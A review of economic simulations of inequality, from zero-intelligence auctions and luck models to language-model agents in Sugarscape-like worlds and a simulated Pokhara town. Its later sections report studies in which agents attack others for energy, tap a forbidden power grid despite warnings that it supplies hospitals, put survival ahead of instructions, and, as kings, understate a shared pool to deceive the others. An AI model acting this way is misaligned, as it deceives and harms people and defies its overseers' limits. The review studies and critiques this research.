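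An auction's efficiency can depend heavily on a rule that looks like a technicality. In Gode and Sunder's auction, every trade cancels all the other standing offers, so traders who have not yet traded can bid again. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* (LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari, 2011) replicated the auction with this rule in 500 simulations of 200 traders and found an average efficiency of 91%. When old offers stayed in place and each trader could bid only once, the average fell to 50%. Every run with the rule was more efficient than every run without it. The traders drew their bids in the same way in both versions, so the market's rules must have caused the difference.

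Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that Gode and Sunder credited the market with something the traders do. Gode and Sunder described the ban on losses as a budget constraint that the market imposes. A real market can stop buyers from bidding money they don't have, but it can't stop them from paying more than the good is worth to them, because that value is private. Refusing a loss is the trader's own decision, and a minimal form of rationality. The table shows that refusing losses raised efficiency in market 4 from 48.8% to 98.2%.

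Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute that prices converge. Prices tend to narrow within a trading period because the buyers with the highest values and the sellers with the lowest costs usually trade early, but the swings start again in the next period. In their comparison, the standard deviation of prices was typically 8.53 with random traders and 1.70 with people. The objection is sound, but an important part of the original result still holds. A market with good auction rules and traders that refuse losses can be highly efficient even if the traders have no memory, learning or skill.

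A highly efficient market can still divide the gains unequally. In the example with three buyers and three sellers, the two best trades create a surplus of 11 at any price that all four traders accept. The buyers get 8 of the 11 units if both trades happen at a price of 5, but only 2 if both happen at 8. The inequality in Gode and Sunder's markets comes from the values and costs that the researchers assign and from chance variation in prices. It does not compound, because every trader receives new values or costs in the next period, whatever it earned before.

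Intelligence has more effect on how the surplus is divided when traders differ in intelligence. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* describes auctions in which adaptive trading programs earned about 20% more profit than the people they traded against, while overall efficiency was similar to that in earlier studies. In a 1990 tournament of trading programs, the winner waited while others negotiated, then took the deal when the bid and ask were close. This strategy depended on having other traders to exploit, and efficiency fell when most of the market used it. A market's total surplus can therefore be high while the more capable traders take a growing share of it.

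### Luck that multiplies

*Talent vs Luck* (Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda, 2018) simulates 1,000 agents over 40 years, in 80 six-month steps. The agents stay in fixed places and do not trade, compete or make choices. Each starts with 10 units of capital and has a talent between 0 and 1 that never changes. Talent follows a bell curve around 0.6, with about two thirds of the agents between 0.5 and 0.7.

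Around the agents, 500 points drift at random. Half represent lucky events and half represent unlucky ones. When a point comes close enough to an agent, one of two rules applies:

- A lucky event doubles the agent's capital with a probability equal to its talent. An agent with a talent of 0.6 benefits from 60% of its lucky events, and the others have no effect.
- An unlucky event halves the agent's capital, however talented it is.

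In the run that Pluchino and colleagues describe in detail, the richest 20 agents ended with 44% of all capital. The richest fifth had 80%, and almost half of the agents had less than they started with. The richest agent finished with 2,560 units and had a talent of 0.61, almost exactly average. The most talented agent, at 0.89, finished with 0.625 units.

Both results follow from repeated doubling and halving. An agent that starts with 10 units needs eight more doublings than halvings to reach 2,560, and four more halvings than doublings to fall to 0.625. The richer agent therefore ends up with 4,096 times as much as the poorer one, a gap of twelve doublings.

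Talent helps, but lucky events are too rare for it to help much. The average agent met only 1.35 of them in 40 years. With that many lucky events, an agent with a talent of 0.7 averages 0.27 more doublings than an agent with a talent of 0.5, or about 20% more capital. An exceptional series of lucky events can multiply an agent's capital by hundreds. Very talented agents would make better use of such a series, but the bell curve puts only about 23 of the 1,000 agents above 0.8. The luckiest agents therefore usually come from the large group with ordinary talent.

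Pluchino and colleagues conclude that the most talented people almost never become the most successful, and they warn against treating success as proof of merit. The warning is reasonable, but the model cannot measure how much luck matters in real careers. They assumed that each event doubles or halves an agent's capital and that talent neither attracts good luck nor prevents bad luck. If talented agents could avoid some bad luck, talent would matter more.

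Luck drives the skew in wealth in this model because it multiplies what an agent already has. Everyone starts with the same capital, and differences in talent are small compared with the final differences in wealth. The agents also have no goals, so differences in desire for wealth cannot explain who becomes richest.

### Returns that differ between owners

Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, modelled 2,000 households that earn wages, save and own shares in their country's capital. Wealth earns a return, which is higher for some households than for others. Over 600 periods, robots and AI take over more of the work, and income shifts from wages to the owners of capital. The model's accounts also cover the rest of the world, and checks confirm that every payment by one party is received by another.

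Each household has a slowly changing "return type" that puts its return above or below the average. Each period, 92% of the difference from the average carries over and a new random change is added. A household that earns 5 percentage points more than average now can therefore expect to earn 4.6 points more in the next period and about 4.2 in the one after that.

To see how this affects inequality, Wossnig changed only the spread of returns, measured as their standard deviation:

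| Spread of returns | Final Gini | Share of richest 1% | Share of richest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.44 | 12% | 35% |
| 0.05 | 0.63 | 24% | 53% |
| 0.07 | 0.75 | 39% | 68% |

A small difference in returns has a large effect because it lasts and compounds. Leaving aside any later luck, a household whose return is one standard deviation above average is about 1.45 times as rich as it would otherwise have been by the time the advantage has faded, if the spread is 0.03. The figure is about 1.85 with a spread of 0.05 and about 2.4 with a spread of 0.07. Some households get several such periods of high returns, and their gains multiply.

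Left unopposed, this process would keep concentrating wealth. The model's distribution settles because several things limit how far one fortune can grow beyond the others. Each household's advantage fades. In every period, new households with little wealth also replace 2% of the old ones, so a household lasts 50 periods on average and only about 13% survive for 100. Wages help poorer households catch up, because saving the same 1 unit increases a household's wealth by 10% if it has 10 units but by 0.1% if it has 1,000.

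These forces can even reduce inequality. The households start with a Gini of about 0.6, and with a spread of 0.03 they end up more equal, although wealth compounds throughout. The Gini rises only if differences in returns push it up more than these forces pull it down.

Wossnig also varied eight of the model's settings together, in about 1,150 runs of a version with a wealth tax, to find out which mattered most for the final Gini. Each setting's Sobol index estimates how much of the variation in the Gini depends on that setting, alone or in combination with others. The index was 0.61 for the spread of returns, 0.24 for the persistence of return types and 0.11 for household turnover. Differences in returns on wealth are therefore the main cause of the skew. The model represents returns as random numbers, so it does not explain why a household earns a high return, whether through skill, good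 advice or luck.

The model's tax rules also affected inequality. A wealth tax of 1% per period lowered the Gini from about 0.63 to 0.19, and a 2% tax lowered it to 0.15. An income tax combined with a universal basic income lowered it only to 0.58. Wossnig cautions that the wealth tax works more smoothly in the model than it would in reality, because the government can take shares at their book value without affecting their price. The government also gradually comes to own most of the country's capital, but the Gini doesn't reflect this concentration because it covers only households.

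The same problem arises when the owner is abroad. In another version of the model, a foreign company owns the AI, charges licence fees worth about 13% of the country's output, and uses the money to buy shares, eventually owning about 70% of the country's capital. Yet the Gini among the country's own households is about 0.54, compared with 0.60 when the AI's owners live there. Inequality looks lower because the Gini leaves out the largest owner.

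This result depends on the licence fee. In a version without it, foreigners started with 60% of the capital, but domestic savers and the government bought them out until their share fell below 5% after about 170 periods. The 70% figure also assumes that foreign owners can spend their income only on the country's assets. If they could spend it on goods instead, they would buy less of the country's capital. Still, the comparison suggests that a continuing income that others cannot compete away can concentrate ownership much more than a large initial fortune.

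### Agents trained to gather, trade and build

In all these models, researchers wrote the agents' behaviour. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, trained their agents with reinforcement learning instead. The agents move around a two-dimensional world, collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. Water and other agents' houses block their way. The agents start with no knowledge of the world or of economics, and the training rewards them for earning coins without doing too much work.

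The agents differed in skill and learned to specialise. Suppose a house takes one piece of wood and one of stone, and earns a skilled builder 30 coins but an unskilled one only 10. Both agents gain if the unskilled one sells its materials to the skilled one for between 10 and 30 coins, so one gathers and the other builds. If many gatherers compete to supply a single skilled builder, the price will fall towards 10 coins and the builder will keep almost 20 coins per house, making their incomes very unequal.

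Zheng and colleagues trained the agents with shared neural-network weights, so a gatherer and a builder can run the same learned policy. They behave differently because they have different skills, locations and resources, not different personalities. In this economy, unequal income comes mainly from differences in ability and place, and trade turns those differences into separate occupations.

The researchers then added a government that also learns. It sets a tax rate for each income bracket, with the same rates for everyone, and can see the agents' incomes and possessions but not their skills. Training is difficult because the agents and the government adapt to each other, so the best behaviour for each keeps changing. Higher taxes make incomes more equal but give agents less reason to work, so the government has to find a balance. Its score is a measure of equality multiplied by total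 output.

Compared with an economy without taxes, the learned policy raised equality by 47% and lowered output by 11%. Its score, equality multiplied by output, was therefore about 31% higher (1.47 × 0.89). The score was also 16% higher than under a tax based on the work of the economist Emmanuel Saez, whose formula accounts for the distribution of income and how strongly earnings respond to taxes. The learned policy had a higher top rate than the other tax systems and gave more to agents with low incomes. Some agents learned to avoid tax by shifting income between tax periods, but the policy still did well.

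These gains depend on how equality is weighted against output. Under the researchers' score, a policy that doubled equality and halved output would rate the same as having no policy. Someone who cares more about output would prefer different taxes, and the same method could produce them.

The advantage over the Saez tax was also less clear outside the main simulation. When people recruited online played the game for money, the learned policy achieved about the same balance of equality and output as the Saez tax, but did better on a measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes. A later paper from the project, *The AI Economist* (2021), reports that the learned policy beat the alternatives in worlds with 4 and 10 agents. In a simpler, one-step economy, its lead over the Saez tax in social welfare was not statistically significant.

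The tax results show that rules can change how unequal an economy is while the agents' skills stay the same. They are weaker evidence about agents' tendency to acquire resources, because the researchers rewarded the agents directly for earning coins.

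## Language-model agents in Sugarscape-like worlds

In the economies described so far, researchers decided how strongly the agents would pursue resources, either by writing a rule that sent each agent to the most sugar or by rewarding it for every coin. Language models already have tendencies from their training, so a researcher can leave the goal out and see what the agents do. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) did this in a world modelled on Sugarscape. Some of the agents killed others for energy when it was scarce, and the researchers took this as evidence of a survival instinct.

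### A world without a stated goal

The world is a 30-by-30 grid where energy takes the place of sugar. An agent gains 50 units when it steps onto an energy source, and it dies when it runs out. It uses 2 units per step when it moves and 1 when it stays put. Sending a message uses 1 unit and producing a child uses 150. An agent sees only the 5-by-5 block of cells around it. It can give energy to another agent in view, or kill that agent and take its energy.

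Each agent kept notes from its last three steps and wrote down its "thoughts and feelings" before it picked an action. Masumori and Ikegami never told the agents to survive, gather or compete. But they did tell the agents that those without energy die and that killing another agent was a way to get its energy, which made survival an obvious thing to think about.

For their test of extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents side by side with 20 units each and no energy sources anywhere on the grid. An agent that stayed still would last about 20 steps, or about 40 if it killed the other at once. Killing could only delay death, but the agents could not see far enough to know that the grid was empty. A second version of the test added one sentence to the instructions: "You are a player in a simulation game." The table gives the percentage of trials in which agents attacked or shared,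 for eight models from OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini):

| Model | Attacked | Attacked, "game" | Shared | Shared, "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 16.7 | 0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
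| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every figure is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model and wording. The gift counts also suggest six trials. Under the game wording, GPT-4o made an average of 0.5 gifts per trial, with a standard deviation of 1.22. One trial with three gifts and five with none would give those figures.

GPT-4o therefore attacked in five of six trials under the first wording and one of six under the second. Five out of six is compatible with a true attack rate from about 36% to over 99%. If the extra sentence had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8% of the time, and GPT-4o had the largest change of the eight models. Zero attacks in six trials is also weak evidence, because a model that attacks in a third of trials has about a 9% chance of making none in six. The two Claude models together made no attacks in 24 trials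 across both wordings, which is stronger evidence, but only about this situation.

Masumori and Ikegami also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but their results don't support this well. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and under the first wording Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Instinct, imitation and the list of actions

GPT-4o mostly stopped attacking once the setting was a game. Masumori and Ikegami interpret this as a sign that its earlier aggression was a real survival response, which they trace to training. People often write about staying alive, and a model that learns to predict their writing may adopt the same priorities.

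A rival explanation, which also starts from the training text, is that the model may simply be continuing the kind of scene that the description resembles. In many stories and games, starving strangers fight over the last supplies. The extra sentence changed neither the agents' energy nor what happened when it ran out, so a drive to stay alive should have persisted, whereas a model imitating stories could easily have switched to a friendlier scene. GPT-4o's results fit imitation better, if the drop is real. But Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials under both wordings. Masumori and Ikegami also tried replacing "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack", and saw similar behaviour, so the word "kill" was probably not the cause.

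The available actions also matter. On a grid without energy sources, an agent could raise its own energy only by attacking. A model looking for the most useful action would soon find that one, with or without an instinct.

These models date from 2024 and 2025 and are much less capable than the best models of late 2026. The closest later experiments use different worlds, so they do not directly repeat the earlier ones, but they help to test the explanations.

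In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five agents ran on newer but much smaller models. They earned energy by answering exam questions and spent it on every token, or piece of text, they generated. An agent could also spend 10 units to sabotage a question so that nobody earned anything from it. Only one agent did, four times. This suggests that making a hostile action available is not enough to make agents use it, although sabotage, unlike killing in the other world, gave the agent no energy.

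The stated goal had a much larger effect. When Hansen and colleagues told the agents to maximise their own energy, none donated any in the main experiment. When the goal was to maximise the group's total energy, donations made up 29% of one agent's actions. Most donations went to the two largest models, which kept running out because they generated more text and used more energy per token. Some donors then ran out too.

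Claude models are violent in some simulations. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, put 16 agents controlled by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a small grid where they lost food every turn, and gave them no advice on how to behave. They made between 19 and 85 attacks per run. Hunger did not make them more violent, since attacks were roughly an eighth of all actions when agents lost the least food per turn and a tenth when they lost the most. In a variant where agents could court partners and have children, there were no attacks. That variant also had a different grid, new ways to communicate and a low rate of food loss, so any of these changes could explain the lack of attacks. Pasichnyk also ran it only once.

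The best evidence for self-preservation in Masumori and Ikegami's study comes from a test with no rival agent. They told an agent to collect treasure to the north, and in one version the path led through poison that would soon kill it. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always went when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always went, even through the poison. The models that held back put survival ahead of the instruction as written, but an agent might avoid the poison because it expects to die before it reaches the treasure, in which case it is still trying to complete the task.

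The experiments support the claim that some models, under some prompt wordings, choose the action that keeps the agent alive. "Instinct" is a stronger claim, because it suggests a drive that persists from one situation to the next. The behaviour can be dangerous whatever its cause, since an agent that kills in imitation of a story still takes its victim's energy. Knowing the cause would still help predict where else the behaviour will appear.

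### Taking what is needed and taking more

An acquisitive tendency requires gathering or keeping more than the task needs, so killing to avoid starvation is not evidence of one. *Human Values Matter* (2026) makes a similar distinction, classifying an attack for the minimum needed to survive as self-preservation and an attack by an agent that is already secure as power-seeking. The two-agent trials cannot reveal power-seeking in this sense, because both agents were starving.

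In another of Masumori and Ikegami's experiments, GPT-4.1 was alone on a grid with energy sources. It gathered nearly 3,000 units of energy in 200 steps, although moving at every step would have used only 400. It had no use for most of this, but it had little reason to stop, because it could store any amount without penalty and its instructions did not give an end date.

Other agents did stop, such as those controlled by GPT-4.1-mini in a world with two rich patches and a limit of 60 agents. They settled down once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce. In the same world, agents controlled by GPT-4o kept exploring, but they may have just tended to keep moving rather than been trying to gather more energy. What agents write is not a reliable guide to what they do. One with 343 units of energy and ten energy sources in view wrote that it was prioritising "systematic energy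 accumulation", then stayed where it was.

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) distinguishes need from surplus more clearly. Four copies of the same model try to survive for 13 turns, using one unit of power each turn. They can draw on a shared battery or tap a power grid that yields 10 units at a time. The instructions forbid using the grid and warn that it supplies hospitals and homes. In the hardest setting, the agents need extra power, and equal shares of the battery would save all four. In the two easier settings, they start with enough power for the whole run.

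Qwen-2.5-72B agents tapped the grid an average of 31.3 times per run in the hardest setting and 19.7 times in the easiest. In the easiest setting, the four agents already had the 52 units they needed in total for the whole run, but they took about 197 more from the grid despite being told that this would harm people. Scarcity increased the tapping but cannot explain most of it. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never tapped the grid in any setting.

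This is much closer to an acquisitive tendency than anything in the two-agent trials. It was also easy to change. When Mohammadi and Yavari added messages describing guilt after an agent tapped the grid and satisfaction after it helped others, Qwen's count in the hardest setting fell from 31.3 to 6.9.

### A shared pool and an agent with more power

Few of these experiments report how resources ended up divided among the agents. One that does is *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), in which four copies of one model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each agent can take up to $30 per round. Whatever remains then doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 is left.

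In each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves in the pool. Taking one more dollar therefore earns the taker 33 cents but costs each of the four agents, including the taker, 25 cents. The taker gains slightly in that round, but the group as a whole loses. If every agent takes $15, half the pool remains, which is enough for it to refill completely. Each agent then earns $20 per round, or $240 over the whole game.

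With equal roles, payoffs were almost equal too: the Gini coefficient was at most 0.022 for all six models in the main comparison, and five of them kept the pool going in every run. Borah then made one agent a "king", who moves last and may take everything that is left. In a further version, the king also announces the size of the pool to the others and may lie about it. The Gini coefficients below are 1 minus Borah's equality score:

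| Model | Gini with king | Rounds survived | Gini with king who announces the pool | Rounds survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.040 | 12.0 | 0.126 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.048 | 3.8 | 0.124 | 2.8 |
| o3 | 0.034 | 7.2 | 0.047 | 8.6 |
| o4-mini | 0.070 | 1.2 | 0.115 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.145 | 2.0 | 0.396 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.347 | 1.0 | 0.449 | 1.2 |

Suppose the three other agents take $15 each and the king takes $72 of the remaining $75, which is close to what happened with GPT-4o-mini. The king earns about 25 and the others about 6 each, for a Gini coefficient of 0.34. But the pool collapses immediately, so the king earns only about a tenth of the 240 it could have earned by taking less.

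A low Gini coefficient can also occur when a shared pool collapses. The o4-mini agents, including the king, all took too much, so their payoffs stayed fairly equal but the pool lasted little more than one round.

The rules let one agent take everything, and the models used this power differently. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions of a separate test, so poor arithmetic does not explain its failure. The results also did not depend on the word "king". When Borah replaced the role names with neutral ones such as "Agent D", GPT-4o-mini still destroyed the pool in about one round and GPT-4o still preserved it for all 12 rounds.

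Kings that could misstate the size of the pool did so in 108 of 115 rounds. Most understated it, which encouraged the others to take less and left more for the king. Among five further models, Grok-4.1 had the most extreme result, with an equality score 75% lower than under equal roles. Its king received almost everything, since the Gini among four agents cannot exceed 0.75.

GPT-4o had the highest attack rate in Masumori and Ikegami's trials, yet it was one of the most restrained kings in Borah's. The rules may explain the difference. A king who waited could earn more in later rounds, while two starving agents had no later gains to protect. In one of Borah's runs, GPT-4o's king took little until the final round, then took a large share because there was no more reason to preserve the pool. This looks more like a response to incentives than a fixed preference for generosity or force.

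### Cooperative agents among traders

Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, tested whether other agents can make an agent less greedy, using a version of Sugarscape with sugar and spice. Half of the 100 agents burn sugar quickly and half burn spice quickly. An agent that burns 4 units of one good per step and finds none will run out within 11 to 21 steps, so most agents need to trade. When two agents meet, they talk and negotiate, and then each decides whether to hand over what it promised. Afterwards they revise their written beliefs about trust, fairness and self-interest.

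The cooperative "seed" agents used Qwen3-14B, a small open model that the researchers had trained on arguments for cooperation from a different game. In that game, teams of five discuss whether to cooperate with another team and then vote. One seed among four ordinary agents raised the cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%. When the seed could vote but not argue, the rate was 38%, so most of its influence came from persuasion.

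In Sugarscape, a population of 100 trained agents had a trade success rate of 91.5%, compared with 21.6% for a population of 100 untrained agents. Both populations had the same instructions to accumulate as much as possible and to treat trust as a liability. Because all the agents in the first population were trained, the result does not show that a few trained agents can change how the others behave.

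The trained agents ignored much of the advice to be greedy and ended up richer than the untrained agents. Agents start with about 130 units on average. The trained agents held an average of 144.6 units when they died, while the untrained agents held 47.5. 85% of the trained agents avoided starvation, compared with only 13% of the untrained ones. Telling agents to be greedy can leave them with less when survival depends on trade.

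To find out whether seeds change the others, Hsing and colleagues mixed trained agents with untrained ones whose instructions were neutral. The table shows the percentage of meetings that ended in a completed trade:

| Share of trained agents | Trained with neutral | Neutral with neutral | Neutral with neutral, steps 61–80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 34.8 | 17.9 |
| 20% | 82.9 | 34.5 | 9.7 |
| 40% | 78.4 | 30.2 | 30.0 |
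| 50% | 76.1 | 38.2 | 55.3 |

Neutral agents traded well with trained agents, but their trading with one another hardly improved, at least until trained agents made up half the population. Even then, their overall success rate rose only from 34.8% to 38.2%. The late figure of 55.3% is more encouraging, but many agents had died by then, and the survivors may have been better traders all along. The trained agents also had altruistic instructions, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of training.

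Hsing and colleagues attribute the weaker influence to the way agents communicate. An argument in the team game reaches every teammate at once, whereas a seed in Sugarscape meets the other agents one at a time, and some have stopped trusting anyone by the time it reaches them.

Their results show that cooperation raised average wealth, but not how evenly the agents shared the gains. In the original Sugarscape, trade helped more agents survive but also made wealth more unequal. Cooperation could have made wealth more unequal here too.

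## Towns and societies run by language-model agents

Unlike the Sugarscape-like worlds, the simulated town of Regmi and colleagues has employers, shops and wages. It also has a record of every payment, which makes it possible to work out where money enters the town, where it stops moving, and how much of the final inequality arose during the run.

### The town and its ledger

The map follows the real buildings of Pokhara's Lakeside. It has 762 businesses, most with menus, and 3,981 priced items. Each of the 100 agents has a wallet and a bank account and sees only what is within 80 metres. An agent chooses among 19 actions, such as walking somewhere, buying food, starting a shift, paying another agent, searching its memory or inviting someone to talk. Business owners can also set prices and pay wages. In most runs, the agents' decisions came from Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model.

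Money enters the town through tourists and leaves through a government account, which also paid for the cash grants. All other payments move money between agents and businesses, and a ledger records each one. An agent that starts with 20,000 rupees, earns 900 for a shift and spends 250 on food must end with 20,650. A separate program ran this check for every agent, and the accounts balanced in all 91 runs that Regmi and colleagues analysed.

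The researchers had started 98 runs. Six stalled within four simulated hours because a third language model, which they had hoped to include in the comparison, kept making faulty calls to the simulation. Another drew 56 tourists, just under the minimum of 56.5 they had set in advance. A standard run lasts two simulated weeks. The researchers originally planned 30 runs of each main condition but ended up with nine, partly because they chose to make the runs longer. They therefore relied mostly on matched-seed comparisons, which need fewer runs.

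### Where the tourists' money went

Regmi and colleagues compared quiet runs, in which a tourist arrived every two hours on average, with busy runs, in which six arrived every hour. Money amounts are in Nepalese rupees, over two weeks:

| | Quiet | Busy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist spending | 87,639 | 1,133,633 | 12.9 |
| Business revenue | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any sales | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
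| Revenue per business with sales | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid to agents | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items with a changed price | 0.27% | 0.32% | 1.19 |
| Gini coefficient among agents | 0.671 | 0.671 | 1.00 |

Revenue rose 4.62-fold because half as many businesses again made a sale, and each of them took in about three times as much. Wages and prices hardly moved, and the small differences in the table could easily be chance. Wages therefore fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. (These figures come from separate quiet and busy runs. In another condition, the researchers sent a 60-hour burst of tourists through a quiet town.)

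Revenue minus tourist spending, which is roughly what residents spent, was about 202,000 rupees in the quiet runs and 203,000 in the busy ones. The tourists' money thus raised business revenue without noticeably raising residents' spending. In a real town, a busy café might hire more staff, who would then spend some of their pay in other shops.

The program does not automatically adjust wages or prices when sales change. Owners have to change them, and they rarely did. The agents made about 28,000 tool calls per run, and only about 18 of those set a price.

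Regmi and colleagues conclude that the gains are concentrated among owners. The businesses certainly kept the money, since their revenue exceeded the wages they paid by about 29,000 rupees in the quiet runs and 1.07 million in the busy ones. But there is little sign that it reached the owners' own accounts. The difference comes to more than 10,000 rupees per agent, over 40% of what the median agent held. Transferring that much to a few owners should have changed the Gini coefficient among agents, but it stayed at 0.671. The coefficient includes the agents' wallets and bank accounts but not what businesses hold, much as Wossnig's household Gini left out the foreign company.

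The businesses' total wealth is harder to interpret because sales cannot account for most of the difference between the quiet and busy runs. It was 9.8 million rupees in the quiet runs and 14.9 million in the busy ones, a gap almost five times as large as the extra revenue.

### A grant that stayed in the bank

One day into each of nine runs, randomly selected households received grants of 5,000 rupees. Each grant was about a fifth of the median agent's wealth and nearly twice the average agent's wages for two weeks. By chance, the recipients had been about 5,200 rupees poorer than the others, so the grant roughly closed the gap.

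Regmi and colleagues tracked that gap over time. After 60 hours, 99.8% of the grant remained, and by the end of the run 96.7% did. Recipients spent an average of 2,096 rupees after the grant, and the other agents spent 1,896. The difference of 200 rupees is 4% of the grant and could be due to chance.

The marginal propensity to consume, which is the share of extra income that people spend, was 3% to 4% in the town, depending on the method. The studies of human households that Regmi and colleagues cite typically put it between 20% and 50%.

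Together, the two experiments help explain why the town's economy is so inactive. Businesses keep the money tourists spend, and households keep the money they receive, so little of it becomes income for anyone else.

### Inequality that was there at the start

Wealth ranks changed more in the longer runs, and the richest agents' share of the wealth also fell:

| Length of run | Runs | Rank persistence | Agents that changed fifth | Final Gini | Share of richest 10% |
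|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9 | 0.964 | 21% | 0.672 | 57.7% |
| 12 weeks | 4 | 0.832 | 45% | 0.654 | 54.1% |
| 26 weeks | 1 | 0.752 | 46% | 0.643 | 51.2% |

Every 12-week run had lower rank persistence than every two-week run, so the first drop is fairly reliable. The last row could be different in another run.

The Pokhara town was very unequal from the start because of how its designers set it up. In the 26-week run, the Gini coefficient began close to 0.67, rose slightly in the first two weeks, then fell to about 0.641 by week 10 and stayed near 0.643. Activity in the town therefore reduced inequality slightly, whereas in the original Sugarscape the Gini more than doubled during the run.

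Regmi and colleagues do not explain how they set the starting balances. They might have given more to agents with businesses or well-paid occupations, or drawn the amounts at random from a skewed distribution. Without that information, we can't infer anything from the high Gini about how language-model agents divide up wealth.

The ranks changed slowly because the agents' income was small compared with their savings. Over two weeks, an average agent earned about 2,600 rupees in wages and spent about 2,000, while the median agent held about 24,000. Saving the remaining 600 rupees would increase the median agent's wealth by only 2.5%, too little to overtake anyone much richer. At the same rate, an agent would save nearly 8,000 rupees in 26 weeks, about a third of the median holding. By then, differences in earnings and spending can change the agents' ranks.

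The Gini could have fallen without any transfer from rich to poor. If every agent had added the same amount to its savings, equal to about 5% of the average holding, the Gini would have fallen from 0.674 to 0.643. But the agents' ranks also changed, which equal saving would not have caused, so they must have saved different amounts.

### Hoarding, habit or nothing to buy

Regmi and colleagues describe agents that kept 97% of a windfall as savers, though keeping that much might suggest an acquisitive tendency. The agents earned more than they spent and kept far more than they needed for daily purchases.

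But an agent intent on getting richer would also try to earn more. With twelve times as many tourists coming to town, the owners in the busy runs could have raised their prices. They left almost all of them unchanged, which looks more like passivity than greed.

The recipients also had no pressing use for the money. Spending 2,000 rupees per fortnight, the median agent could live on its savings for almost half a year. There may also have been little to buy, since food is the only purchase that Regmi and colleagues name among the tools, and an agent that has just eaten has no reason to buy more. The comparison with human households is therefore not quite fair, because a person who receives an unexpected payment can repair the roof, repay a debt or buy a phone. Two weeks is also a short time to spend a windfall. The poorest recipients had more reason to spend and could have responded more strongly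 than the average.

Agents' invitations to talk to each other failed 97% of the time, mostly because an agent was already in as many conversations as the platform allowed. All 1,413 attempts to accept an invitation failed. These failures may have affected the economy too, because an agent that can't start a conversation can't ask its employer for a raise or persuade a friend to go out for dinner. The agents received the same error message thousands of times and kept sending invitations anyway. This is further evidence that they acted out of habit, because an agent with a clear plan for its time or money would probably have given up on an action that almost never worked.

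The best explanation therefore seems to be that the agents are passive and have little to buy, although the experiments do not rule out a preference for holding money. Regmi and colleagues suggest, but did not try, reminding owners that they can raise wages when business is good. This would show whether wages stay flat merely because owners don't think of changing them. A similar test for the grant would be to offer the agents more things to buy, such as a new roof or a phone. If they still kept 97% of the money, hoarding would become a more plausible explanation.

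### Changing the model and removing memory

Regmi and colleagues also changed one feature of the town at a time. They replaced Qwen with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, in nine matched pairs of runs. In six pairs they removed the agents' memory tools, and in another six they used a different layout that assigned agents to different places. The table shows how each change affected the two-week results:

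| | Different model | No memory | Different layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | +5.8% | +0.4% | +0.1% |
| Rank persistence | −4.3% | −0.1% | +0.2% |
| Median wealth | −22.9% | −4.1% | −0.2% |
| Agents that changed fifth | +62.4% | −9.0% | −7.5% |
| Failure rate of economic actions | +110.4% | −4.4% | −15.5% |

With the different model, each of these outcomes moved in the same direction in all nine pairs. If the model made no difference, the chance of that for any one outcome would be 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.4%. Removing memory had no detectable effect on wealth, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, because with only six pairs a change would have to go the same way in all of them to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

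The different layout was supposed to have no effect, and it did not change wealth. But economic actions failed less often in all six pairs, and agents made 9% more tool calls. Small changes in those two measures are therefore weak evidence of an important effect.

The gpt-oss results make the town's lack of wealth movement seem less likely to be a general feature of language-model agents. The matched runs should have started with the same balances, yet the median agent finished about 5,500 rupees poorer with gpt-oss than with Qwen, roughly twice the average agent's wages for the period. A good deal of money must therefore have moved within two weeks with gpt-oss. Inequality was also higher, and more agents changed places in the wealth ranking.

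Some of the difference may come from errors. Regmi and colleagues had to double the length of gpt-oss's replies and repair a fault that had corrupted 16% to 35% of its actions. Even after these fixes, its economic actions failed about twice as often as Qwen's. But a failed purchase moves no money, so failures alone would not obviously make wealth more mobile. It would help to know whether the median agent's money went to richer agents, businesses or the government.

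Both models are small and much less capable than the best models of late 2026. Regmi and colleagues also caution that they studied only one town, which had no government policy. They add that its prices were sticky partly by design, because menu prices stay at their starting values until an owner changes them. They have released the data from every run but not the simulation, so other researchers can check the accounts but cannot easily rerun the town with a stronger model.

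### A society with jobs that require education

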